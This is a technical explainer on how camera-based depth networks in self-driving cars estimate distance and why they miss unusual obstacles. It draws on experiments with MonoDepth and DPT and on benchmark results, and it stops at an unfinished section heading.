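# Unusual Obstacles and Camera-Based Distance Estimation in Self-Driving Cars: Failures, Safety Assurance and Testing

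## How does a self-driving car judge distance with cameras?

Self-driving cars need to estimate how far away things are, and many do so partly or entirely with cameras. One technique is monocular depth estimation, in which a neural network estimates the distance to every point in a single camera image. The output is a depth map, an image in which each pixel holds an estimated distance instead of a colour. These networks are trained on large collections of driving images, which contain many examples of cars, lorries, cyclists and kerbs.

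Eventually, though, a car will approach an object that wasn't in its network's training data, such as a ladder or a piece of furniture that has fallen off a lorry. The network still produces a distance for those pixels, because it produces one for every pixel, but nothing in its training guarantees that the distance is right. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, and the depth map showed flat road in their place.

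### What a camera image loses

A pixel records the colour and brightness of light arriving from one direction, but not how far that light travelled. A small object nearby and a large one further off can therefore produce the same picture. In *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call the problem ill-posed because many different scenes fit one image equally well. To estimate distance, a car can use a second camera, its own motion, or learned knowledge of how scenes usually look.

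Two cameras side by side see the same object at slightly different places in their images. The shift between the two places, called the disparity, shrinks as the object gets further away. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ the spacing between the cameras, the distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{\text{disparity}}$$

With a focal length of, for example, 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, an object at 10 m shifts by 35 pixels between the two images, and a one-pixel error changes the distance estimate by about 30 cm. At 70 m the shift is only 5 pixels, and measuring it as 4 gives an estimate of 87.5 m. Dong, Garratt and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-Time Monocular Depth Estimation for Robotics*, list this long-range inaccuracy as the main limit of stereo vision, along with the difficulty of aligning and calibrating the cameras. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation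 using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) also noted that stereo had not become standard equipment.

A car can use its own motion instead of a second camera to judge distance. As it drives, nearby things move across the view faster than distant ones, an effect known as motion parallax. This method is least reliable straight ahead. *End-to-end depth from motion with stabilized monocular videos* (2018) derives the relation between image shift and depth and shows that small errors in the shift cause large errors in depth near the point the camera is heading towards, which is where an obstacle in the car's path lies. Such an obstacle barely moves in the image and grows only slowly. For example, a car doing 108 km/h with a camera taking 30 frames a second covers one metre per frame, so an object 50 m ahead and 30 pixels wide grows to 30.6 pixels in the next frame. Waiting for more frames helps,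 but other traffic moves in the meantime.

The last option is to use cues within one image. Van Dijk and de Croon list eight that the study of human vision has identified, including occlusion, converging lines, the fineness of texture and the blueish haze over far-off hills. For ordinary driving images they expected only two to be of much use. One is apparent size. An object of true height $H$ that appears $h$ pixels tall is at distance

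$$Z = \frac{f}{h}H$$

The other is the ground contact point, the place in the image where the object's lower edge meets the road. If the camera sits at height $Y$ above the road, the horizon is at image height $y_h$ and the contact point is at $y$ (counting downwards), then

$$Z = \frac{f}{y-y_h}Y$$

With the same 700-pixel focal length and a camera 1.5 m above the road, an object whose contact point is 35 pixels below the horizon is 30 m away. Estimating distance from apparent size requires the object's true size, which is unlikely to be known for an unusual object. Using the contact point works for objects of any size, but it assumes that the road is flat, that the camera's height and tilt have not changed, and that the object visibly touches the ground.

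Nobody programs either formula into a depth network. The network ends up with whatever regularities predicted distance in its training images.

### How a depth network learns

The network is a function $D = f_\theta(I)$ that turns an image $I$ into a depth map $D$. Training adjusts its internal numbers $\theta$ to reduce a measure of error called the loss.

In supervised training, the correct distances usually come from lidar. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, which gives a direct measurement of distance at each point the laser hits. The points are accurate but sparse, and most pixels in a matching camera image get none. The simplest loss is the average gap between the estimated distance $y_i$ and the measured distance $y_i^*$ over the $n$ pixels that have a measurement:

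$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-y_i^*|$$

Every labelled pixel weighs the same here. A pixel on a child counts for no more than a pixel on a hedge.

*The Fourth Monocular Depth Estimation Challenge* (2025) attributes the rise of self-supervised training to the high cost of collecting lidar data. With stereo pairs, the network uses the left image to predict how far each pixel should shift. A program applies those shifts to build a synthetic right image, and the loss is the difference between that image and the real one. The second camera is needed only during training. With video, a second network estimates how the camera moved between two frames. The program uses the estimated depth and motion to predict one frame from the other, then compares the prediction with the real frame. Video alone cannot determine the overall scale, because doubling both the distances and the camera's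 movement predicts the same images.

Training from video also assumes that the scene is static. *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Perception* (2021) describes how this fails for a car driving ahead in the same direction. The car hardly changes position in the image, just like a very distant object, so the network learns to place it much too far away. This produces well-known "dark holes" in the depth map, and later training methods mask out such pixels. The holes are still a useful warning, because the network learned the error by minimizing its training loss as intended.

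### KITTI, and why a good average says little

The best-known test for these networks on roads is KITTI, a collection of driving images with matching lidar measurements. Its lidar covers only about 5% of the pixels in an image. *Sparsity Invariant CNNs* (2017) turned the raw recordings into 93,000 labelled frames by overlaying 11 laser scans per frame and then deleting every lidar point that clearly disagreed with a stereo reconstruction. This raised coverage to 16.1% and removed a lot of measurement noise. It also removed labels from glass and reflective surfaces, where lidar and stereo rarely agree, so errors on those unlabelled pixels don't affect a network's score.

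Researchers usually report two numbers. The absolute relative error is the average error as a share of the true distance, and the threshold accuracy $\delta_1$ is the share of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the recent network MoGe-2 reaches a relative error of 4.80% and a $\delta_1$ of 98.19% on KITTI. Before scoring, they rescale and shift each network's output to best fit the true distances. This allows a fair comparison of shapes but hides any overall error of scale, which matters because a car needs distances in metres to brake. *DrivingDepth* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of pixels within 0.2 m of the truth. Depth Pro, which uses only images, estimated 29.93% of pixels to within that margin on driving data.

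A rare object barely affects any of these averages, because most of the score comes from road, buildings and vegetation. In two collections of road-obstacle images described in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), the obstacles fill 0.12% of the pixels. In a KITTI image, that would be about 560 pixels, perhaps 90 of them with a label. If a network as good as MoGe-2 estimated the whole obstacle to be at twice its true distance, the relative error for that image would rise from 4.80% to about 4.91%, and $\delta_1$ would fall from 98.19% to 98.07%. If one image in a test set of 1,000 contained such an obstacle, the overall error would rise by roughly a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

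*Introducing a Class-Aware Metric for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Bader, Eisemann and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder version of this from work at Porsche. In one scene, the network Metric3D V2 had a lower average error than Depth Anything V2 (3.77 m against 6.00 m), but it blurred partly hidden objects into the background and lost the outlines of a pole and a car mirror, which Depth Anything V2 showed clearly. The paper's metric, which scores each class of object separately, rates Depth Anything V2 slightly better (28.98 against 29.97, where lower is better). The depth maps are more convincing evidence than this small difference in scores.

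Their remedy also has a gap, because it gives almost no weight to unusual objects on the road. They weight each class by how often it appears in 22,385 German injury crashes, where other vehicles account for 62.06%, cyclists and pedestrians for 30%, and the catch-all "other object" for 0.75%. This is sensible if the aim is to reflect ordinary crashes.

### From the camera to the brakes

Depth estimation is different from object detection. A detector draws boxes around things and sorts them into predefined classes, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist, so it may mislabel or miss anything outside those classes. A depth network has no list of classes, so in principle it could register a ladder as readily as a car. That possibility is much of its appeal as a safeguard.

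Both belong to perception, the stage that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In this stage, some cars also run an occupancy network, which predicts which parts of the surrounding space are filled, regardless of what fills them. Many cars also carry radar, which sends out radio waves and measures distance from their echoes. The change in the echo's frequency shows how fast an object is approaching. Like lidar, radar covers the scene sparsely, and each sensor has its own blind spots.

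Prediction follows perception and estimates where other road users will go. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. An obstacle can cause failures at several of these stages.

The car may miss the object. The depth map shows road where the ladder lies, and no other part of the perception system detects it. The distances for the ladder's pixels are wrong, but this counts as a miss because the planning system has no object to steer around. A system's miss rate is the share of real obstacles it fails to detect.

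The car may detect an object but misjudge its distance. A car travelling at 72 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 39 m to stop. If it overestimates distances by just under 25% and starts to react only when an obstacle seems 39 m away, the obstacle is actually about 31 m away, and the car hits it at roughly 37 km/h. The $\delta_1$ measure still counts all of these estimates as accurate. Bader and colleagues suggest penalizing overestimates more heavily than underestimates, because an underestimate would have made the car brake early.

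The car may instead locate the object correctly but respond wrongly. Its planning software might dismiss the detection as a false alarm or swerve into an occupied lane, and better depth estimates would not fix either error.

### Who is responsible for the driving

The consequences of a camera miss depend on whether a human must supervise the system. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it and is supposed to catch what the cameras miss. An automated driving system does all the driving without human supervision, within stated conditions. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, and they do not cover driver assistance systems, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

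A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. A company can keep its cars out of snow or off motorways, but it cannot usefully exclude unfamiliar objects, because a car would have to detect the object to determine that it had left its domain.

A manufacturer writes a safety case for the system's use within that domain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The safety case might include the claim that the car detects any obstacle in its lane early enough to stop. A KITTI score would be weak support for that claim, for the reasons above.

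### Four kinds of unusual obstacle

An unusual obstacle is an object on the road whose kind, shape or appearance is rare or absent in the system's training data. Researchers call such input out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the network's training data. An object that is common on real roads can therefore still count as unusual. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes an early dataset, Lost and Found (2016), which contains 42 types of object that could realistically appear on a street, including toys and animals.

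For camera-based distance estimation it helps to sort these obstacles by which cue they take away.

- Unfamiliar shape. A detector has no class for the object, and apparent size gives no distance because the true size is unknown. An overturned trailer is an example.
- No visible contact shadow. The contact shadow is the dark region directly beneath an object standing on the road. Diffuse light can wash it out, and an object lying flat may hardly cast one. The lower edge is then harder to find.
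- No contact with the ground. If a chain hangs 0.8 m above the road, 15 m ahead of a camera mounted at 1.5 m, the road visible just below the chain is 32 m away. A system that takes the chain's lower edge for a ground contact point will place it there. The lower edge of a load overhanging at 2 m appears above the horizon, where the contact-point formula gives no sensible distance at all.
- Low contrast with the road, such as a strip of grey tyre on grey asphalt. Stereo and motion methods need distinctive points to match, and Dong and colleagues note that low-contrast surroundings offer few. Self-supervised training has the same weakness, since grey matched to the wrong patch of grey costs almost nothing in the loss.

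One object can belong to several of these kinds. A grey plank jutting from the back of a lorry on an overcast day has an odd shape, casts little shadow, does not touch the road and blends into the asphalt behind it.

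## Why did a depth network see flat road where a fridge stood?

A depth network's KITTI score does not show which regularities in its training images the network relies on. In 2019, van Dijk and de Croon of Delft University of Technology looked for these regularities by treating each network as a black box, altering an image in a controlled way and measuring how the depth map changed. Their paper, *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, compares the method to psychological experiments on people.

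The study tested four published networks, which differ mainly in their training. MonoDepth learned from stereo pairs, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner from video, and Semodepth from a mixture of measured distances and self-supervision. The fridge and the dog came late in the study, after experiments that established how the networks estimate an object's distance. Those earlier findings made the fridge result surprising.

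### Two cues that agree in ordinary pictures

The formulas for distance from apparent size and from the ground contact point both follow from similar triangles. In a simple camera model, light travels in a straight line through the centre of the lens and lands on a sensor one focal length $f$ away. A point at distance $Z$ and height $X$ above or below the camera's axis therefore lands $fX/Z$ pixels from the centre of the image. The top and bottom of an object of true height $H$ land $h = fH/Z$ pixels apart, which rearranges to the apparent-size formula, $Z = fH/h$.

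The camera is a height $Y$ above the road, so a point on the road at distance $Z$ appears $fY/Z$ pixels below the horizon. This gap shrinks towards zero as $Z$ grows, which is why a flat road seems to run up to the horizon and stop. An object's contact point is on the road, so its gap is $y - y_h = fY/Z$, which rearranges to the contact-point formula, $Z = fY/(y-y_h)$.

Dividing one relation by the other removes the distance altogether:

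$$\frac{h}{y-y_h} = \frac{H}{Y}$$

With a camera 1.65 m above the road, a car 1.5 m tall spans 91% of the gap between its contact point and the horizon, whether it is 10 m or 50 m away. The two cues therefore give the same distance in any ordinary picture of cars on a flat road. A network could use either and get the same score, so testing on normal images would not reveal which one it had learned.

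Van Dijk and de Croon set aside the other six cues on their list, partly because KITTI's resolution is too low for fine texture or focus blur to help much and its scenes are too short-range for haze. Occlusion shows which of two objects is in front but not how far away either is.

### Pasting cars at the wrong size

To make the cues conflict, van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of some KITTI images and pasted them into others. They labelled each cut-out with its position relative to the camera, such as one lane to the left, and marked the empty spots in each target image, so that the results stayed plausible. They did not know the true distance of a pasted car, so they used relative distances. A car at its original size and position had a relative distance of 1.0, which they increased to 3.0 in steps of 0.1.

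If $Z$ is the original distance and $Z'$ the new one, a realistic move shrinks the car by a factor of $Z/Z'$ and shifts its contact point to

$$y' = y_h + (y-y_h)\frac{Z}{Z'}$$

For example, if a car's contact point starts 120 pixels below the horizon, moving the car to a relative distance of 3.0 shrinks it to a third of its size and puts its contact point 40 pixels below the horizon. One set of images changed both size and position, another changed only the position, and a third changed only the size. The estimated distance was the average of the depth map over a flat patch on the car's front or rear. An average over the whole car would have been affected by the car's estimated length, which might depend on its apparent size.

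When position and size changed together, three of the networks stayed close to the true relative distance, and LKVOLearner overestimated it. Pasting a car into a picture was evidently not enough to upset the estimates. When only the position changed, all four networks still roughly followed the distance. Semodepth placed the cars somewhat too near, the others placed them somewhat too far, and MonoDepth's estimates varied more than before. When only the size changed, none of the four distance estimates changed, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size.

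This makes some sense, because by the ratio above, a 1.5 m car shrunk to a third of its size on the same contact point is geometrically identical to a car half a metre tall at the original distance. Van Dijk told TU Delft that he and de Croon realized only late in the research that they had a similar impression when a shrunken car low in the picture looked to them like a remote-controlled toy driving close by.

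Position clearly dominated the estimates across networks with quite different training, but apparent size also had some effect. When only the position changed and the size stayed fixed, the estimates differed from those for the realistic set, although they should have matched if size played no part. The paper's summary that the networks ignore apparent size therefore goes slightly too far.

In his doctoral thesis, *Visual Navigation for Tiny Drones* (2024), van Dijk suggests two reasons why a network might rely on an object's position in the image rather than its size. First, the networks are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole image. These filters respond to a pattern wherever it appears but not at every size, so position may be easier for the network to measure than scale. Second, position may be the more accurate cue when the camera's height and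 angle hardly vary. Cars differ in height, so a network that treated every car as 1.5 m tall would place a 1.8 m van 17% too close.

For unusual obstacles, reliance on the contact point looks like good news, because the formula contains no $H$.

### When the camera tips by one degree

The contact-point formula includes the horizon's position in the image, which shifts as the car moves. Braking tips the nose down, and bumps and slopes also change the camera's angle. A network could locate the horizon in each image, or it could rely on the horizon being roughly where it was during training.

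Van Dijk and de Croon tested this first on MonoDepth with unaltered KITTI images, comparing the true horizon from the lidar data with the horizon implied by the depth map. On a flat road, disparity decreases linearly up the image and reaches zero at the horizon, so they fitted a line to the disparities of the road pixels and extended it to zero. The slope between true and estimated horizon would be 1 for a network that located the horizon perfectly and 0 for one that used a fixed horizon. MonoDepth's slope was 0.60, rather than the 0 or 1 they had expected, with a correlation of $r = 0.50$ over $N = 1892$ images.

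That correlation is modest: the true horizon accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the estimated one. The horizon also moved by no more than about 10 pixels either way in these images, and any error in the lidar-based horizon would have flattened the slope. To get around both problems, van Dijk and de Croon cut a smaller window out of each image at seven different heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre. This imitates tipping the camera by a known angle of up to two or three degrees. In an earlier version of the paper, from May 2019, they give MonoDepth's slope in this test as 0.71, with a much stronger correlation of 0.92. The other three networks also underestimated the shift.

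An example with values close to KITTI's shows how much this matters. Take a focal length of 721 pixels, a camera 1.65 m above the road and an object 20 m ahead. Its contact point lies

$$y-y_h = \frac{721 \times 1.65}{20} \approx 59.5 \text{ pixels}$$

below the horizon. Tipping the camera by one degree moves everything in the image by $721 \times \tan 1° \approx 12.6$ pixels. If the nose dips and nothing corrects for it, the contact point appears only 46.9 pixels below the place where the horizon used to be, and the formula gives 25.4 m. If the nose rises, the gap becomes 72.1 pixels and the formula gives 16.5 m.

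MonoDepth's partial correction would reduce these errors. If it corrected 60% of the shift, and that correction carried over fully from the horizon to the object, the estimates would be 21.8 m and 18.4 m. The errors grow quickly with distance. For an object at 40 m, the uncorrected estimates are 69 m and 28 m, and the partly corrected ones are 48 m and 34 m. Braking shifts the estimates in the dangerous direction, because the car's nose dips and everything on the road ahead seems further away.

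Differentiating the formula shows where this growth comes from. A small error $\Delta y$ in the contact point's row changes the distance by roughly

$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fY}\,\Delta y$$

so one pixel is worth 34 cm at 20 m and 1.3 m at 40 m. This limit comes from the geometry and applies to conventional software as much as to a network. Stein, Mano and Shashua, in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, derived bounds of this sort for a cruise control that used one camera to keep its distance.

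Van Dijk and de Croon then found that shifting the window also changed the estimated distances of obstacles. They could test this only on MonoDepth and Semodepth because, according to their conference poster, the other two networks predict depth only up to an unknown scale. Shifting the window does not change how far an object lies below the horizon, so a network that measured from the horizon would have given the same distance each time. The networks evidently relied in part on the object's absolute row in the image. People do something similar. In an experiment with prism glasses that van Dijk and de Croon cite, participants judged distance from the angle below their expected eye level, not from the visible horizon.

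Sideways tilt had a similar effect. All four networks underestimated it. In one depth map on the poster, tree trunks that clearly lean in the photograph appear upright.

In all of these cases the network detects the object but gets its distance wrong. More varied training seems to help. Van Dijk reports that his student Benjamin Keltjens found that such networks can learn to handle a moving camera if its angle varies enough in their training images. Other groups have given the network the camera's angle as an extra input, or used software to estimate the horizon separately.

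### The fridge, the dog and the default road

When van Dijk and de Croon ran MonoDepth on the pasted objects, the depth map showed a car as an obstacle but the fridge and the dog as flat road. De Croon told TU Delft that the result surprised them because the position cue should have worked for any object.

Each pixel of the missed objects received the distance of the road that would be visible there if the object were absent. For a spot at height $q$ on an object at distance $Z$, that distance is

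$$Z_{\text{road}} = Z\,\frac{Y}{Y-q}$$

The distance estimate is correct at the object's foot, where $q = 0$. With the camera at 1.65 m and the object 20 m away, a spot half a metre up, perhaps on the dog's back, is estimated to be 28.7 m away, and a spot one metre up the fridge door 51 m away. These errors are large, but the estimated points form a smooth surface that continues the surrounding road, so a planning system would detect nothing unusual.

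Earlier tests that van Dijk describes in his thesis suggest why the network estimated the depth of flat road rather than some arbitrary value. When he gave MonoDepth a completely white image, the depth map showed a hint of ground among a lot of nonsense. When he added a single thin horizontal line, the map showed a floor below it and a sky above. He also turned a street photograph upside down, so that trees and sky filled the lower half, and MonoDepth still estimated that half to be closer than the upper half, where the road now was.

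MonoDepth had learned to treat the lower part of an image as ground receding towards the middle, unless something in the picture overrides this default. The default is right for most pixels in most KITTI images. The pasted car contained whatever is needed to override it, but the fridge and the dog did not.

### What makes MonoDepth register an obstacle

To place an obstacle in the depth map, a network has to locate both its contact point and its outline, so it can fill in the area between them. The fridge and the dog differ from cars in colour, texture and shape. Van Dijk and de Croon examined these differences one at a time.

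To test the effects of colour and texture, the researchers altered whole KITTI images and measured MonoDepth's accuracy in the usual way. Two versions kept the pattern of light and dark, but one removed the colours and the other replaced them with false ones. Two others removed texture by painting each class of object a single flat colour, either the class's average or an arbitrary one.

| Images | Absolute relative error | Within a factor of 1.25 |
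|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 12.4% | 84.1% |
| Greyscale | 13.0% | 83.1% |
| False colours, light and dark kept | 12.8% | 81.6% |
| Flat arbitrary colours | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| Flat average colours | 24.4% | 69.1% |

Changing the colours made the network's depth estimates only slightly worse, but removing the texture made them much worse. The arbitrary flat colours gave better results than the realistic ones, perhaps because neighbouring areas contrasted more strongly. Van Dijk and de Croon concluded that contrast between areas, and light and dark patches within objects, matter more than colour.

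This table is weak evidence about obstacles because its scores are averaged over whole images and because painting everything flat removes texture from the road as well as from the objects. It mainly rules out the idea that the network missed the fridge because the fridge was an unusual colour.

Shape doesn't explain it either. In the May 2019 version, van Dijk and de Croon pasted two triangles into a street scene, one filled with car texture and one plain black. MonoDepth detected both as obstacles, at distances determined by their lowest points. Van Dijk's thesis describes a similar result with two black rectangles of equal size, in which the one placed higher in the image appeared further away. KITTI's street scenes contain no floating black triangles, so an object can appear in the depth map even when it is entirely unfamiliar to the network.

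The researchers next removed parts of a car from the image. When they cut out the middle and left only the outline, the depth map hardly changed, as if the network had filled in the rest. The side and bottom edges alone were enough to produce an almost complete car in the depth map. Without the bottom edge, the map showed only the two sides, as thin, separate objects.

That pointed to the lower edge, which on a car is mostly the contact shadow. Van Dijk and de Croon found this dark band under almost every car in the KITTI images. They then pasted in an artificial shape and varied the brightness of its bottom edge from black to white and the edge's thickness from 0 to 15 pixels, testing each combination on 60 backgrounds. For comparison, they used shapes with realistic texture and shapes filled in completely.

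An edge worked well only if it was both dark and thick. A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error below 10%. A white edge failed, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly as a black one. Black edges gave smaller errors than realistic textures, and filling the whole shape gave the best results. Van Dijk and de Croon suspect that a filled shape covers background edges that the network might otherwise mistake for part of the outline.

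Finally, they painted a black shadow under the fridge and another under the dog, and both appeared in the depth map. The map showed the fridge only up to the horizontal edge between its two doors. For a car that needs to brake, this is far better than showing open road, but a system that had to judge whether it could pass under something would get the wrong answer.

The explanation changed during 2019. The May version attributed the misses to the lack of a strong edge at the contact point, and de Croon told TU Delft that the pasted-in white fridge had not contrasted enough with the road. He concluded that training sets should include low-contrast conditions. The experiment on the bottom edge, which is not in the May version, suggests that the edge's darkness matters rather than its contrast. If so, the network could still miss a white fridge on black asphalt, despite the strong contrast at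 its base.

### Why cars have the right kind of edge

The 13-pixel figure may explain why cars would be easy for such a network and flat-bottomed objects hard. A car stands on wheels, with a dark gap between the bumper and the road. If the figure refers to pixels of a full-size KITTI image, 13 of them cover about 18 cm of an upright surface at 10 m and 36 cm at 20 m. The gap under a car is similar in height.

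A fridge lying on the road has no such gap. The only dark region at its base is the shadow it casts on the asphalt, which the camera views at a shallow angle. To fill 13 rows of the image, that shadow would have to stretch about 1 m towards the camera when the fridge is 10 m away, and about 3.6 m when it is 20 m away. With the sun behind the camera, the shadow would fall on the far side of the fridge.

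This comes from geometry, not from the paper's results. And 13 pixels is where the average error for a black edge fell below 10%, not a threshold for detection. Still, if MonoDepth depends on a thick dark band, many real objects would lack one, and a picture taken at a slightly different time of day might give a different result.

The same dependence could produce false alarms. The network treated the black triangles and rectangles as obstacles, although they were only shapes in a picture. Van Dijk and de Croon did not test dark marks that occur on real roads, such as fresh tar or the shadow of a lamp post. KITTI contains many shadows that fall where there is no obstacle, so the network may well have learned that some shadows do not indicate one.

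### How strong is the case against the missing shadow?

Put together, the car, the fridge and the dog allow a small comparison between familiarity and the dark lower edge.

| Object | With a dark lower edge | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Detected | Only its sides, as two thin objects |
| Fridge | Detected up to the edge between its doors | Flat road |
| Dog | Detected | Flat road |

Adding a dark lower edge made the unfamiliar fridge and dog appear in the depth map, and the familiar car broke up when its lower edge was removed. This is good evidence that the dark edge affected MonoDepth's output, since nothing else about the fridge or the dog changed when the shadow was added. Unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the misses, but it may have contributed, because the car still left some trace in the depth map without its lower edge, while the fridge and the dog left none.

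The table is based on very few pictures, however. The fridge and the dog are illustrations, and van Dijk and de Croon report no miss rate for either. They judged detection by looking at the depth maps and stated no rule for when an object counts as detected. Mortimer and Wünsche repeated the MonoDepth tests in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (2023) and say they reproduced the original results. Yet they describe the lower half of the fridge without a shadow as partially detected, whereas the original paper reports flat road. Whether a car would treat a faint bulge in a depth map as an obstacle depends on the rest of its software.

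The bottom-edge experiment is more systematic, but it measures average distance error, which does not separate shapes the network missed from shapes it placed too far away. A missed shape produces a large error because the depth map shows the background there instead. An average error of 40% could mean that the network placed every shape somewhat too far back, or that it missed some completely and placed the rest well. The errors are also relative to MonoDepth's estimate for a realistic shape, not to the true distance. "Under 10%" therefore means that MonoDepth places a bare black edge at nearly the same distance as a whole object, not that this distance is correct to within 10%.

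An object cut out of one photograph and pasted into another usually loses its shadow, and its lighting may not match the new scene. The car cut-outs included the dark band under the car, but the fridge and dog cut-outs had none. The first comparison, in which the car appeared and the other two did not, was therefore partly a comparison between objects with and without shadows. Adding the shadow afterwards largely corrected this. Because a real fridge on a real road would usually cast some shadow, the original misses are weak evidence of how often MonoDepth would overlook one. Anyone who uses image insertion as a release test will face the same problem.

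Van Dijk and de Croon also did not show that the finding holds for other networks. They ran the pasted-car and camera-angle experiments on all four, but tested obstacle recognition only in MonoDepth. The poster makes the strongest claim, that unfamiliar objects can be detected "only when a dark shadow is present along their bottom edge". The paper says more cautiously that detection "is not always reliable and depends on factors such as" a shadow, which fits the evidence better. In his thesis five years later, van Dijk describes the requirement as contrasting outlines together with a dark shadow, and adds that the shadow may not carry over to places unlike KITTI.

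The paper does not settle why MonoDepth learned this, but it names two likely causes. The first is too little variation in the training images. If nearly every obstacle in KITTI has a dark band beneath it, a network loses almost nothing by relying on that band, and training on images of pale or shadowless objects should fix the problem. The second is something inherent in convolutional networks, in which case more images might not be enough. Keltjens's result favours the first explanation for errors of camera angle, but it does not concern missed objects. When Mortimer and Wünsche ran the fridge test on DPT, which uses the newer transformer design, the fridge appeared in the depth map even without a shadow. But DPT was also trained on a larger and more varied set of images, so either explanation could still be right.

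## Do newer depth networks still miss unfamiliar objects?

In 2023, Mortimer repeated the 2019 experiments on MonoDepth and the newer network DPT for *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*. MonoDepth applies small filters, while DPT uses a transformer, which divides the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other.

DPT detected the fridge without a shadow, and adding one made no noticeable difference. When Mortimer simulated changes in camera pitch, the horizon in DPT's depth map followed the true horizon more closely than MonoDepth's did. To estimate the distance to a pasted car, DPT still relied on where the car touched the ground, but less than MonoDepth did, and it also used the car's apparent size. However, when Mortimer shrank a car without moving it, DPT, like MonoDepth, did not correctly place it further away.

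Editing images to show only parts of a car exposed other weaknesses. DPT detected the upright parts better than MonoDepth, but both networks struggled with the thin horizontal edge of the roof. When only the middle of the car remained, both placed it 2 to 4 m further away than the whole car, possibly because its lowest visible edge was now higher in the image. An overhanging load also has a raised lower edge, so DPT might well detect one but place it too far away. DPT might completely miss a chain or a barrier arm across the road, since these are also thin and horizontal. These last two points are guesses from a handful of edited images, none of which showed a real object suspended above a road.

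### Better data or a better design?

DPT uses a transformer, and it was also trained on MIX 6, a large mixture of image collections from different cameras, before its final training on KITTI. Mortimer could not tell whether the transformer or the training on MIX 6 made the fridge appear.

Where to expect DPT's next failure depends on whether its improvement came from the varied training images or the transformer. If it came from the images, DPT will probably fail on whatever MIX 6 lacks, which developers could find and add. If it came from the transformer, the improvement should extend to objects absent from all training images. But the remaining weaknesses, such as with thin horizontal parts, might then also come from the design, in which case more images would not remove them. Training MonoDepth on MIX 6 and DPT on KITTI alone would help separate the two explanations, but the 2023 study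 did not do this.

### Which is nearer, and by how many metres?

Many later networks are general-purpose, trained on huge mixtures of images so that they work with unfamiliar scenes and cameras. The best known are Depth Anything, Metric3D, UniDepth and Depth Pro, and they do not all produce the same kind of output.

Some estimate relative depth, which gives the order and rough proportions of distances but not their size in metres. If the network's output for a pixel is $\hat{d}$, the true distance is

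$$Z = a\hat{d} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are unknown and can change from image to image. (Some networks do the same with the inverse of distance.) Suppose a network outputs 1 for a ladder and 2 for the lorry beyond it. With $a = 20$ and $b = 0$, the ladder is 20 m away, and a car doing 72 km/h cannot stop in time. With $a = 60$ it is 60 m away, and the car has room to spare. The relative depth map is identical in both cases. As *The Multipath Blind Spot* (2026) points out, recovering metres from such a network requires a cue from outside it.

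Metric depth is distance in metres, which is what a braking system needs. A car has one outside cue that most cameras lack, because its manufacturer knows how high the camera sits above the road. Elazab, Gräber and colleagues (2024), in *MonoPP*, used this to train a network at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, from ordinary video. During training, a second network compares two frames and estimates $\gamma$, the height of each point above the road divided by its distance. For a level camera at height $Y$ above a flat road, the distance is then

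$$Z = \frac{Y}{\gamma + (y-y_h)/f}$$

If $\gamma$ is zero, this becomes the contact-point formula. If the network mistook a fridge door for road, it would therefore give the door the distance of the road behind it, as MonoDepth did.

Comparing frames during training should prevent this, because anything that stands above the road shifts against it as the car moves, even if the network doesn't recognize it. But the shift almost vanishes near the point the car is heading towards, and Elazab and colleagues exclude unreliable pixels there from this part of the training. In the car, the network also receives only a single image, so it has to rely on the cues it learned.

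The most thorough recent test of metric depth is *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). It covered 11 recent networks and 4,406 images from seven collections, with and without the camera's exact focal length where a network could run both ways. An image counted as a failure if the estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for fewer than half of its pixels. Failure rates ranged from 7.7% to 44.0% across the networks.

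In 78.8% of the failures, the network got the shape of the scene right but its overall scale wrong. When Jiang and colleagues multiplied each failed depth map by the single number that best matched the true distances, 98.3% of them passed. This correction identifies the type of error but can't be used in a car, which has no access to the true distances. A scale error makes every distance wrong, including the distance to an obstacle that the network has detected. If a car travelling at 72 km/h needs 39 m to stop but its network overestimates every distance by 50%, the car starts to react 26 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 48 km/h.

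Two of the seven collections, KITTI and DDAD, contain driving images. Across all the evaluations, about 9% of results on KITTI and 13% on DDAD were failures. Scale was the only error in 95% of the KITTI failures but in only 52% of the DDAD failures. In the rest, part of the scene's shape was wrong too. KITTI is by far the more familiar test, and results on it seem to overstate how well these networks recover the shape of a road scene.

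Knowing a depth network's design and which datasets it trained on is evidently not enough to predict its errors, even on roads like those in its training data. Metric3D v2 and the metric version of Depth Anything 3 use the same type of transformer, and both had DDAD among their training data. Yet Depth Anything 3 produced flawed shapes in 50% of DDAD images, while Metric3D v2 did so in at most 23%. Among networks that had never trained on DDAD, the rate ranged from 22% to 59%.

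None of these rates measures how often a network misses obstacles. A ladder fills far less than half of an image, so a network could predict flat road in its place and the image would still pass.

### What sets the scale

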